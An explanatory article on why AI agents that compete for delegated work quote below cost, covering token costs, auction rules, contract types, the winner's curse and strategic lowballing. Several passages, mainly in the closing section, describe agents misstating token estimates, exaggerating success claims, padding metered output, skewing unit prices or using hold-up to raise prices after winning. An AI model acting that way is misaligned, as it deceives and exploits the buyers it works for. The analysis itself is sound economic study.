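# Underquoting of effort and cost by AI agents that compete for delegated work

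## What a quote is and who pays when it is too low

Underquoting means giving a buyer a figure below the expected cost of the work. Builders and garages sometimes do it, by mistake or on purpose. AI agents are software systems in which a language model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. They now give quotes too, and their quotes can be too low for the same reasons and for some new ones.

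Suppose a small company finds a bug in its billing software. It posts the bug report online with the tests a repair must pass, and three AI agents offer to fix it for $6, $9 and $10. The company accepts the $6 offer. The repair works but costs $12 to make, and the contract determines who covers the other $6. It is harder to tell why the quote was too low, because the agent could have misjudged the job or lowered its price to win.

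The buyer is the person, firm or AI agent that delegates the task and chooses who does it. The operator runs the agent, pays its computing bills and collects what it earns. An estimate is the agent's expectation of the tokens, money or time the job will take, or of its chance of success. A quote is the price or statement of effort that the agent gives the buyer, and it can differ from the estimate. The overrun is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the quote, here $6.

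### What a job costs an agent

Most of the computing bill is for tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to fix 500 real bugs from open-source projects, four times each. On average, an attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and reading accounted for more of the cost than writing.

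An agent works in rounds. In each round the model picks an action, a tool carries it out (opening a file or running the tests, for example), and the result is added to a record that the model rereads from the top in the next round. If every round adds 5,000 tokens to the record, ten rounds mean reading 275,000 tokens and twenty rounds mean reading 1,050,000, so doubling the length of the job almost quadruples the reading. Providers reduce the cost by storing the record and charging much less to reread it. Even so, when Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was the largest item at every stage, although a token of new output cost roughly 80 times as much. According to *TokenCast* (2026), this compounding is partly why token use is hard to forecast.

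Unproductive work also costs money. The most expensive of a model's four runs on the same bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. The more expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and beyond a moderate level of spending they were no more likely to succeed. Models also spent more on the bugs that all of them failed to fix than on those that all of them fixed, probably because they had no reliable way of detecting when to stop.

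How hard a job looks to a person is only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Of the bugs that professional developers expected to fix in under fifteen minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Buyers can also cause overruns by describing a job in too little detail. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token spend by 29.7% in its experiments.

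Finally, an engineer has to read the repair before it goes live. At $60 an hour, six minutes of reading costs $6, as much as the whole winning quote. A quote that covers only tokens leaves out this cost.

### How a buyer picks an agent

The simplest arrangement is a posted price. Each operator lists a fee for a kind of job, and the buyer picks from the list. The operator sets the fee before seeing the particular job, so the fee has to cover the average cost of jobs of that kind.

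Otherwise the buyer can hold a procurement auction, in which sellers bid to do the work and, other things equal, the lowest price wins. If the bids are sealed, no bidder sees the others' figures. Under a first-price rule, the winner receives the amount it bid, $6 in the example. An agent that bids exactly its cost earns nothing, so it has a reason to bid higher, and only the risk of losing keeps its bid down.

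Under a second-price rule, the $6 agent still wins but receives the next-lowest bid, $9. Its bid determines whether it gets the job but not what the job pays, so an agent that knows its cost can do no better than to bid that cost. If the cost is $8, bidding $6 instead changes the outcome only when the lowest rival bid falls between $6 and $8, and in those cases the agent wins a job that pays less than it costs. This argument depends heavily on the agent knowing its cost, because an agent that wrongly believes the job will cost $6 will honestly bid $6.

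A buyer with a single bidder can get the same effect by setting a secret reserve price, the most it will pay, before the bid arrives. If the bid is below the reserve, the agent gets the job and receives the reserve price. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) simulated such auctions for six models and 93 real software bugs, drawing each reserve at random between zero and one dollar.

Price alone is a poor guide when agents differ in quality, so a buyer may rank bids by a score instead. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a simulated job market, AI-Work, whose standard score multiplies the agent's reputation raised to the power 0.6 by the ratio of the buyer's budget to the price raised to the power 0.4. If the company has a budget of $10, the $6 agent has a reputation of 0.5 and the $9 agent has a reputation of 0.8, their scores are 0.81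 and 0.91. The $9 agent therefore wins, ignoring the random noise that AI-Work also adds. When a score includes agents' claims about themselves, such as their chance of success, an agent can raise its score by exaggerating instead of cutting its price.

Software makes any of these methods easy to run. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that an AI agent acting for the buyer can collect and compare many quotes at once. A tender for the billing bug might therefore draw thirty bids as easily as three.

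### Who pays for the overrun

Here is the same job, with its $6 quote and $12 cost, under four kinds of contract. The metered row assumes the operator charges exactly what it spends.

| Contract | Buyer pays | Operator's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $6 | loses $6 |
| Metered billing | $12 | breaks even |
| Payment only on success | $6 if the repair passes, otherwise nothing | loses $6, or $12 if it fails |
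| Overrun shared equally, $8 price ceiling | $8 | loses $4 |

*Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, describes a fixed price as putting "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs" on the contractor. This protects the buyer from a low quote as long as the operator finishes the job, but the operator can walk away. Suppose the operator is paid $6 on delivery, has already spent $6, and now sees that finishing will cost another $7. It would lose $1 more by finishing than by dropping the job, so it is better off dropping it unless a penalty or a damaged reputation would cost it more than $1.

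It can also finish the job badly. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an operator that privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, while the buyer sees only the quality of the result and pays a share α of its value. Each extra token improves the result by less than the one before, so the operator stops when the next token would cost more than it brings in. Quality then comes to

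M × (1 − τ/α),

where M is the best that the language model can do and τ is the smallest share at which the operator spends anything at all. If τ is 0.1, a share of 0.5 gets the buyer 80% of the best quality and a share of 0.2 gets it only half. At a low share the operator may also do better with a cheaper and weaker model. A fixed price is harsher still, because once the work passes whatever check the buyer makes, further tokens add nothing to the operator's pay. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to mathematics problems and exam-style questions, so the percentages may not carry over to software repair, but the direction should.

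Under metered billing, the buyer pays for any overrun instead of the operator, because the quote is only a forecast and binds nobody. Bai and colleagues note that users of coding agents learn the cost when the task is finished and pay even if it fails. The full $6 overrun overstates the buyer's loss. If the $9 agent would have finished for $9, the buyer would have paid $3 of the overrun anyway, and believing the lower quote cost them the other $3.

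Billing by the token also gives an agent a reason to write artificially long responses, and much of its work is invisible to the client, as Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*. If the operator adds a percentage margin to every token, this comes close to "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost" contracting, which the *FAR Overhaul*, a revision of the same US rules, forbids. Those rules do permit plain cost reimbursement when nobody can estimate the cost well enough to fix a price, as is true of a good deal of agent work, but they attach a ceiling that the contractor exceeds at its own risk. They also permit contracts like the one in the table's last row, where the two sides share an overrun by formula up to a maximum price. A buyer who pays by the token can set a spending cap as a similar ceiling, but risks paying for a job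 that stops halfway.

An operator who is paid only on success bears the cost of failed attempts as well as expensive ones. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains that such a payment has to cover both the agent's cost and the risk that honest effort fails. If an attempt costs $8 and succeeds four times in five, the break-even price is $8 ÷ 0.8 = $10. An agent that quotes $8 will spend $40 on five jobs and collect $32 on average. Fradkin and Krishnan compute bids this way and add a $2 penalty for each failure, which would raise the break-even price here to $10.50. Under this contract, an agent that forecasts its token use perfectly can still underquote if it overestimates its chance of success.

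The two sides also have to agree on what counts as success. Under its current price structure, which dates from April 2026, the customer-service software company Zendesk charges for each request that its AI agents resolve. *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, from The Pricing Conundrum, says that finding evidence of a resolution that both vendor and customer accept is much harder than naming the outcome.

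### Error and deliberate reduction

An overrun has two possible sources, and a simple identity separates them:

overrun = (actual cost − estimate) + (estimate − quote).

Suppose the winning agent expected the billing repair to cost $8 but quoted $6, and the work cost $12. Of the $6 overrun, $4 is forecasting error ($12 − $8) and $2 is deliberate reduction ($8 − $6). Better forecasting could remove the error but not the deliberate reduction, which will persist as long as winning at that price seems worthwhile to the agent.

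Competition can increase both amounts. A buyer who takes the lowest quote tends to pick the agent with the most optimistic estimate, so winners underestimate more than bidders in general (the winner's curse). Competition also tempts agents to lowball, or knowingly quote below expected cost and count on recovering or escaping the loss later. The reduction is negative when an agent adds a margin to its estimate. If the agent had added $1 and quoted $9, the overrun would have been $3, and the margin would have hidden part of a $4 error.

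The estimate is harder to observe than the quote or the cost. The buyer sees the quote, and a buyer billed for metered usage eventually sees the cost, but the agent may not disclose its estimate. An agent that produces a price in one step may never have formed a separate estimate at all. Experiments can address this by asking for the estimate first. Fradkin and Krishnan did so and then calculated each bid from the answer by formula, so any underquoting in their auctions can only come from error in the estimate.

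An agent can deliberately quote low without lying. A price of $6 commits the operator to that sum but is not a claim about what the job will cost. "This will take about 400,000 tokens" is a factual claim, and an agent that says it while expecting to use 800,000 is lying. If the agent believes the estimate and it turns out to be too low, the agent has made an honest error.

Some low quotes and some overruns are not underquoting. One agent may simply use fewer tokens than another. On the same set of bugs, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, so an operator running GPT-5 could have quoted far fewer tokens than its rivals and been right. A disclosed introductory discount is not underquoting either. An operator that says "this costs us about $8, and we charge new customers $6" is selling below cost, and the $2 difference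 appears in the identity, but the buyer knows the real cost and can plan for the end of the offer.

Bad luck is the hardest cause of an overrun to identify, because it is part of the error term. Suppose $8 was a fair estimate, correct on average over many runs of this job. If the most expensive run costs twice as much as the cheapest, and the average is midway between them, the most expensive run costs about $10.70. A $12 bill is slightly above that ordinary range but well within the extremes that occur, so one job can't show whether the agent was unlucky or estimated too low. Over fifty jobs, luck mostly averages out, and an agent that still runs well over its estimates has been estimating too low.

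### Where agents bid for work in late 2026

Markets where agents compete for jobs are new. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one in beta on June 30, 2026. It has one section that lists agents at prices set by their builders and another where agents post work and pay when they receive results, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* reports that agents bid on the posted jobs and that 50 service providers took part in a closed trial before the launch. Payment for complex work is held in escrow until delivery, while standardized services charge per call. Other AI agents vote on disputes, according to *Okx Agent Task*, a directory entry for the software on Claude Code Marketplaces. OpenTask, another marketplace where agents hire agents, supports bids, counter-offers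 and contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), OKX's marketing chief, who has a commercial interest in the forecast, thinks that commerce between agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years.

Most of the evidence on how AI agents quote comes from simulations and benchmarks that leave out important features of a real market. AI-Work's main experiments generate the quality of a job from a hidden skill number, and no agent does the work. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed in which agents submit sealed prices with written proposals, comes closer to a working market and tracks how often a buyer pays less than 95% of the winning bid. Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live trial in which six models bid for real bugs and then tried to fix them, but they call the setup "not a real market but market-like". The experimenters paid every model's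 computing costs, so no outside operator stood to lose money on a bid that was too low.

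## How the lowest of several honest estimates comes out too low

The winner's curse can produce a quote below cost even when every agent is honest and right on average. The lowest estimate tends to fall further below the true cost as more agents bid.

### Common and private cost

A cost is common if it would be about the same for every bidder and each bidder estimates it with some error. The fault in the company's billing software may touch one file or nine, and the number doesn't depend on which agent makes the repair. A cost is private if the true amount differs between bidders, for example when one operator pays less per token. Most jobs have some of both. Bilginsoy's *Labor Market Regulation and the Winner's Curse* classifies natural conditions and the future state of the labor market as common in construction, and a firm's overhead and its crew's productivity as private.

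*Procurement Auctions with Renegotiation and Wealth Constraints* (Chang, Salmon and Saral, 2013) reports an experiment with four sellers. Each seller's cost is its own private amount plus a shared amount, which is the average of four signals, one for each seller. Each seller sees only its own signal, so its three rivals know something about its cost that it does not.

The winner's curse therefore arises only when part of the cost is the same for every agent. If costs are entirely private, an agent that quotes $6 for the billing repair learns nothing about its own cost from a rival's $9, which reflects only the rival's costs. If the cost is common, the $9 is evidence about the winner's own job. An agent that estimated $6 and beat quotes of $9 and $10 learns that two others looked at the same bug and expected it to cost more.

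### The size of the gap

Let the true cost be C, and let each agent's estimate be C plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Every agent is therefore right on average.

With two bidders, the lower estimate equals the average of the two estimates minus half the distance between them. The expected value of that average is C. The distance is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation s√2, so its mean is 1.13s. The lower estimate is therefore 0.56s below C on average.

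With n bidders, the lowest error is above some value x only if all n errors are above x, which happens with probability (1 − F(x))ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single error falls below x. By numerical calculation from this distribution, the lowest estimate is on average 1.16s below the true cost with five bidders and 1.54s below with ten. The chance that the lowest estimate is too low is 1 − (½)ⁿ, or 75% with two bidders and 97% with five.

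The table gives the average lowest estimate for a job that costs 100, with s = 20. The right-hand column is for agents whose errors resemble each other.

| Bidders | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 94 |
| 5 | 77 | 88 |
| 10 | 69 | 85 |
| 30 | 59 | 80 |

If five agents quote what they expect the job to cost, the winner therefore collects about 77 for work that costs 100. The gap is proportional to s, so the loss doubles when a job is twice as hard to predict.

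Several of the bidding agents may run on the same language model and overlook the same difficulty, so their errors may be correlated. Each error then has a part that all the agents share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every estimate together, so picking the lowest does not select for it. If the errors of any two agents correlate at r, the individual part has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), and the gap is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 the factor is one half, which raises the average winning estimate from 77 to 88.

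This helps the winner, but it can mislead the buyer. In the example, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 17 and the individual part only 10, so five quotes can all be 17 too low yet close enough together that the buyer mistakes their agreement for accuracy. These shared errors average out over many jobs, but a shared bias does not. If, hypothetically, the common model underestimated every job by 15, the winning estimate would average 73.

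### The markup for winning

A bidder can protect itself by working out, before it bids, what the job would probably cost if its own estimate were the lowest. With five bidders and independent errors, that cost is its estimate plus 23. If all five add 23, the one with the lowest estimate still wins, and the average winning bid is 100. With ten bidders, each has to add 31, because the lowest of ten estimates tends to be further below the true cost than the lowest of five.

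The reasoning carries over to other distributions. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, let each estimate fall anywhere within a distance ε of the true cost, all values being equally likely. A bidder that holds the lowest of N estimates should then expect a cost of

its estimate + ε × (N − 1)/(N + 1).

If ε is $12, the correction is $7.20 with four bidders and $9 with seven. Bidders also add a profit, which shrinks as competition increases. In this auction's equilibrium, where no bidder could gain by changing its rule, everyone adds about $12 in total with either four or seven bidders. Profit makes up $4.80 of that with four bidders and $3 with seven, so competition lowers the profit by as much as the correction grows. Bilginsoy points out that beyond a certain number of bidders, the correction can outweigh the effect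 of competition, so that bids rise as more firms take part.

An agent gains little by making the correction if its rivals don't. If one of the five agents adds 23 and the other four add nothing, it wins about one job in thirty instead of one in five. It still loses about 14 on each job it wins, because it now wins only when its underestimate is even larger. The right markup depends on how many rivals there are, how widely their estimates vary and how they bid, and an agent bidding in a sealed tender on an open marketplace may know none of this.

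The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled bidders who leave the correction out, wholly or in part, in what they called cursed equilibrium. As Chen, Eden and Wang (2021), in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, explain, a cursed bidder correctly predicts how its rivals bid overall but underrates the connection between their bids and what they know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake:

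perceived payoff = χ × (payoff if rivals' bids carried no information) + (1 − χ) × (true expected payoff).

In the five-bidder example, a bidder must add 23 to its estimate to break even. It adds nothing at χ = 1 and about 12 at χ = 0.5. If all five bidders add about 12, the winner loses about 12 on each job.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the mistake with the "wallet game". Alice and Bob each have a wallet holding between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each sees only their own. They bid for the contents of both wallets, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Alice has $30, expects Bob to have $50, and bids $80. If Bob follows the same rule, she wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases, he has $15 on average, so on average she gets $45 and pays his bid of $65.

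Cursed equilibrium assumes that bidders know how their rivals bid. Learning that takes experience, and bidders with enough of it ought to have noticed their losses too. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) keep the mistaken inference but no longer require correct beliefs about how others play, which suits newcomers better. They also cite recent experiments that trace much of the curse to trouble with contingent thinking, which here means reasoning as though one had already won. In one, people bid against computer players that copied their own earlier bids, and the results counted against the idea that cursed bidders simply hold false beliefs about their rivals.

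### Disappointment without an auction

Choosing the lowest estimate can disappoint a buyer even when no agents compete. Suppose the company has five bugs that would each cost 100 to repair, and its only agent estimates all five with the same independent errors as before. The company repairs the bug with the lowest estimate, expects to pay about 77, and pays 100 under metered billing. This is the optimizer's curse, which affects anyone who chooses among uncertain estimates. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

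Public works can show the same pattern. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) argues that when forecasts influence which projects go ahead, selection alone may cause cost overruns, even if the forecasts are unbiased. An agency that finds overruns across its finished projects can't conclude from them alone that its forecasters were optimistic or dishonest.

The chooser can correct for this by pulling each estimate toward the average. If true costs vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors have the same standard deviation, then on average half of any departure from 100 is noise, so an estimate of 70 should be read as 85. After this adjustment, the lowest estimate is no longer too low on average. An agent with a purely private cost can make the same adjustment from its own records, without knowing who else is bidding. With a common cost, the adjustment is not enough,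 because the losing estimates contain further evidence about the job.

### Oil companies and builders

AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* credits the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 paper by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco. Arco had won everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. The three claimed that the industry was earning poor returns on offshore leases because winning bids were too high. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have often disputed whether the curse exists in the field. Low returns alone are weak evidence for it, since a company can also lose money on a lease it valued sensibly.

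Laboratory auctions avoid that problem because the experimenter knows the true value. Thaler (1988) recommends a classroom version in which students bid for a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winner will probably overpay.

Dyer and colleagues ran auctions in which bidders competed to supply an item of unknown cost and the lowest bid won. Economics students took part in three experiments, and local construction executives with an average of more than twenty years' experience took part in a fourth. The cost lay between $50 and $250, and each bidder received an estimate within $6, $12 or $24 of it. With four bidders, the equilibrium bidding rule would have earned the winner about $5 per auction. Instead, students lost $0.37 on average and executives lost about $1, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.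 In both groups, about two-thirds of winning bids were below the cost a bidder should expect if their estimate is the lowest.

When the number of bidders went from four to seven, the executives' average loss rose from $0.57 to $1.98 with estimates accurate to within $12, and from $2.77 to $3.22 with estimates accurate to within $24. They bid slightly higher against more rivals, but not by enough to prevent the larger losses. In some rounds the experimenters also announced the highest estimate that anyone had received. Equilibrium theory predicted that this would lower the winning bid by $1.60, but the winning bid rose by $2.91, as one would expect if the bidders had not realized how optimistic their own estimates were.

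Only five executives took part, though, and successful builders can't be losing money like this on every contract. Dyer and colleagues accept the point. They attribute the difference to construction costs being partly private (one executive asked what his overhead was supposed to be) and to firms learning rules of thumb that suit their own market but did not suit the laboratory. On this view, competition in the industry removes most firms that never learn to correct their bids.

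Bilginsoy tested whether builders correct for the winner's curse, using 452 bids on 54 school projects in British Columbia. In March 1992 the province fixed a wage scale for public construction, which made a large common cost easier to predict, so contractors who had been padding their bids against the curse should have needed less padding. Before the change, bids rose with the number of bidders, as expected if firms correct for a common cost, but afterward they fell as competition increased, which fits costs that are mainly private. The test is indirect, because Bilginsoy assumed that contractors bid sensibly and looked for the kind of cost that would explain their bids. Still, firms that ignored the curse would have had little apparent reason to charge more when they faced more rivals.

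Construction bidders may also be able to learn from underestimates without losing much, because their estimates are close together. In the school auctions, the winning bid was on average 1.9% below the next-lowest before the change and 0.9% below it after. For offshore oil leases, Bilginsoy cites a gap of 50%.

### Software bids

Software is harder to estimate, and its sellers seem to learn less. In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen describes inviting 35 providers to quote a fixed price for the same project and hiring four of them. He chose one mainly for its low price, two for a mixture of price and competence, and one mainly for competence. The first three had cost overruns of 130% to 174%. The fourth charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest and had an overrun of 15%. Four projects are too few to separate the effect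 of price from that of competence, and some of the low bidders may have underbid on purpose. But providers with relevant experience bid up to 60% more on average than those without it, so the lower bids tended to come from less experienced providers.

A formula in Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* connects these overruns to the distinction between common and private cost. If providers are right on average, the expected overrun, as a share of the average estimate, is

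(1 − k) × (1 − w).

Here w is the chosen provider's estimate divided by the average estimate, and k is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, multiplied by the spread of actual effort and divided by the spread of estimates. k measures how much of the difference between two estimates reflects a real difference in effort. If each provider has its own cost and knows it, k is 1 and there is no overrun. If the job would cost every provider the same, k is 0 and the whole apparent saving disappears.

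Jørgensen's example uses a correlation of 0.6, estimates that vary twice as much as actual effort, and a chosen estimate that is half the average. That makes k equal to 0.3 and the expected overrun 35% of the average estimate. If the average estimate is 100 hours, the provider that estimated 50 will need about 85, which is 70% more than its estimate. Jørgensen checked the formula against real data and found its predictions quite accurate.

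The same paper analyzes vWorker, an online marketplace where clients hired programmers for small jobs. Its records cover 785,326 projects and nearly 4.8 million bids. Jørgensen analyzed the 111,487 projects that drew more than one bid and cost at least $100. At the same measured level of skill, choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with a 9% increase in the frequency of failure. A project counted as failed if the client rated it poor or worse, or canceled it after a dispute. However, Jørgensen measured failure rather than cost, and a low price may reflect weaknesses that past ratings don't capture.

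In a more controlled experiment, described in Jørgensen's slides *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, 20 developers estimated and then completed the same five tasks. Lower estimates carried a higher risk of overrun. The slides also report that in-house projects, which involve no choice between providers, have no overrun on average. If that holds generally, much of what looks like optimism among software firms comes from the way clients choose them. *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that few providers are aware of the effect. In interviews, bid managers commonly told Jørgensen that they respond to a tender with many bidders by bidding as usual or more aggressively.

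The evidence from builders and programmers therefore differs on whether experience removes the winner's curse. Dyer and colleagues offer a reason. They expect the curse to be "strongest in the start-up phase of a market" and where participants come and go too quickly to learn. Marketplaces for AI agents, such as the one OKX opened in June 2026, fit that description.

### Auctions between language models

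In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake. They ran auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering. Each model bid only against copies of itself. Every bidder was told to maximize its expected profit and wrote a short plan before bidding.

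Bidders in these auctions were buying, so the highest bid won and the danger was paying too much. In the private-value auctions, each bidder knew what the prize was worth to it. In the common-value auctions, the prize was worth the same amount to everyone, between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw a figure up to 20 above or below that amount.

When values were private, GPT-5-mini followed the theoretically best rule almost exactly, deviating by an average of 0.1% in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. With a common value, it made substantial errors. The two measures are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that the model could work out how much to bid and had trouble only when winning carried information. In the common-value auctions, all five models deviated more under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule, where the winner pays the next-highest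 bid.

Shah and colleagues then varied the number of bidders, using only GPT-4o. The table shows the winner's average profit and the share of winners that made any profit.

| Bidders | First price: average profit | First price: winners in profit | Second price: average profit | Second price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
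| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

In first-price auctions with seven bidders, no winner made a profit. The second-price rule reduced losses because the winner paid a price based on a less extreme estimate, but with six or more bidders this was no longer enough to prevent them.

People show a similar decline. Shah and colleagues cite 1986 experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which people lost $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties* quotes findings that appear to come from the same study but are hard to reconcile with those figures. In the quoted findings, bidders made consistent profits at first, and the winner's curse returned once six or seven took part. In both accounts, results get worse as more bidders take part.

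When agents compete for delegated work, the lowest estimate wins and the winner is paid too little, whereas the winner of an auction to buy something pays too much. The arithmetic is the same. If five agents honestly quote their estimates for the job that costs 100, a first-price rule pays the winner about 77 and a second-price rule about 90, so the second-price rule cuts the average loss from 23 to 10. It is less certain that language models bid the same way when they estimate costs, since Shah and colleagues did not test that version.

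Part of GPT-4o's loss may also come from a simpler mistake. If the seven-bidder auctions used the standard range of values, the prize was worth 24.5 on average, so a loss of 5.55 means that the winner paid about 30, more than the prize could ever be worth. A bidder could avoid such a price by bidding no higher than the top of the range, without reasoning about its rivals. The newest of the five models dates from August 2025, and current models may make both mistakes less often.

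In a separate test, GPT-4o bid in fifteen rounds of sealed-bid auctions with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt, but its bids came no closer to the best bidding rule. Its errors were about as large as in its private-value auctions, so this test probably did not involve the winner's curse and does not show whether a model could learn from a run of unprofitable wins.

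## Bidding below cost on purpose

An agent can underquote even when its estimate is accurate. If it expects the billing repair to cost $8 but bids $6, it is lowballing and counting on recovering or escaping the $2 loss. If the agent expects to gain an amount R after winning, its break-even quote is its expected cost minus R, and competition pushes its bid toward that figure. R depends on what the contract allows and what the buyer can check.

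Psychologists also use "low-balling" to mean a way of getting people to comply. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argue that it works because people who have agreed to something tend to stick with it after the terms worsen. This helps explain why lowballing in the economic sense can succeed. A buyer who has already picked an agent may accept a price increase that would have made them choose a rival a day earlier, even if switching would still cost nothing.

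### Raising the price after winning

An agent that bids below cost can recover the loss most directly by renegotiating the price once the buyer depends on it. This works only if the buyer can't hold the agent to the original terms and would lose something by replacing it. The agent must also foresee this when it bids. Suppose an agent is halfway through a job and finishing will cost it another 50. A newcomer would have to spend the same 50 plus 30 to catch up. The first agent can then ask for almost 80, and the buyer still wouldn't save money by switching. Economists call this hold-up, where one side exploits the time or money the other has already sunk into the deal.

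Hold-up can also change who wins. Suppose agent A would spend 100 on a job and could extract 30 later, while agent B would spend 90 and could extract 5. A breaks even at a quote of 70 and B at 85, so A wins although its costs are higher. At those quotes, the buyer pays A 100 in total, when B would have done the job for 90. If A knows B's break-even quote, it can win by quoting just under 85 and collect about 115 in total. If neither agent could raise its price later, B would win at just under 100. *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement* (De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl, 2023) gives a general version of this example, in which the higher-cost bidder wins because it bargains better.

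In their model, the price of extra work that turns out to be necessary is

αv + (1 − α)c,

where c is what the extra work costs the winner, v is the most the buyer would pay for it, and α is the winner's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Suppose a job costs 100 and has an even chance of needing extra work with c = 20 and v = 60. If the winner must absorb the extra cost, its break-even bid is 110. If it can renegotiate with α = 0.5, it charges 40 for the extra work. After spending 4 on the negotiation itself, it gains 16 half the time, so its break-even bid is 92.

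The bid falls by 18, but 10 of that is harmless, because the winner no longer has to insure the buyer against extra work. Only the other 8 comes from profit the winner expects to make by renegotiating. A buyer who sees bids drop after a contract becomes easier to reopen therefore can't attribute the whole drop to lowballing.

### Charging for changes

Buyers often change a job after awarding it, and the agent already at work is the obvious one to make the change. Lowballing the original job pays if the agent can predict the changes and will earn more from them than they cost. The second condition seems to fail in highway paving, where Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, found that adapting to changes cost 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. According to De Jaegher and colleagues' summary of the study, firms that expected extra payments for changes bid higher,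 because disruption and haggling cost them more than the payments brought in.

An agent can also skew its unit prices to profit when quantities change. Suppose a buyer asks for one price per file changed and another per test written, and ranks bids by their total for 10 files and 10 tests. Each file and each test costs any agent $1. An agent that has studied the code and expects 20 files can bid $1.60 per file and $0.20 per test. Its total is $18, which beats a rival's at-cost bid of $20. If the job does need 20 files, the buyer pays the agent $34, while the rival would have charged the $30 that the work costs.

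*Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) studied sales with the same structure. Firms bid a price per unit for each species of tree. The Forest Service computed the total bid from its own estimates of volume, but the winner paid for the volumes it actually harvested. Bidders had information about the volumes that the estimates lacked, and they skewed their bids as theory predicts. Because they were buying rather than selling, the profitable skew was reversed, with high prices on species that were scarcer than estimated. A bidder can profit from a skewed bid without making a false statement or renegotiating, as long as whoever ranks the bids uses quantities that the bidder knows are wrong.

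### Walking away

An agent can also escape the loss by abandoning the job if it turns out to be expensive. Suppose a job will cost 60 or 140 with equal chance, so its expected cost is 100. The winner learns which before it spends anything, and if it defaults it loses only a deposit of 10. At a bid of b, it earns b − 60 when the job is cheap and loses 10 when the job is expensive. It breaks even when

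½(b − 60) − ½(10) = 0,

which gives b = 70. A larger deposit raises the break-even bid one for one until the deposit reaches 40 and the bid reaches 100. At that point, finishing the expensive job costs the agent no more than losing the deposit.

The last two columns of the table give the buyer's average total cost, minus any forfeited deposit the buyer keeps. In the first of these, a replacement finishes the expensive job for 140. In the second, delay and repeated work raise that to 160.

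| Deposit | Break-even bid | If the job costs 140 | Buyer's average cost, replacement at 140 | Buyer's average cost, replacement at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | agent defaults | 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 70 | agent defaults | 100 | 110 |
| 40 | 100 | agent finishes | 100 | 100 |

The low bids save the buyer nothing on average, and any extra cost of replacing the agent is a pure loss.

The deposit also affects who wins. If a job could cost either 50 or 130, an agent with plenty to lose would bid 90 and lose to an agent that bids 70 because it has only 10 at stake. Birulin (2014), in *Optimal Auctions of Procurement Contracts*, cites a model by Charles Zheng in which the contractor with the fewest assets wins and is also the most likely to default. Birulin reports that more than 80,000 US contractors filed for bankruptcy between 1990 and 1997 and left unfinished projects with liabilities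 of over $21 billion, though these figures don't show how many of them had bid low on purpose.

Larger deposits help the buyer in Birulin's model, but an earlier model by Keith Waehrer gave the opposite result. Much of the difference seems to come from what happens after a default. Birulin's buyer has to pay extra to get the job finished, whereas in Waehrer's model a lower chance of default makes the party running the auction worse off. Large deposits also keep out honest operators that can't spare the money.

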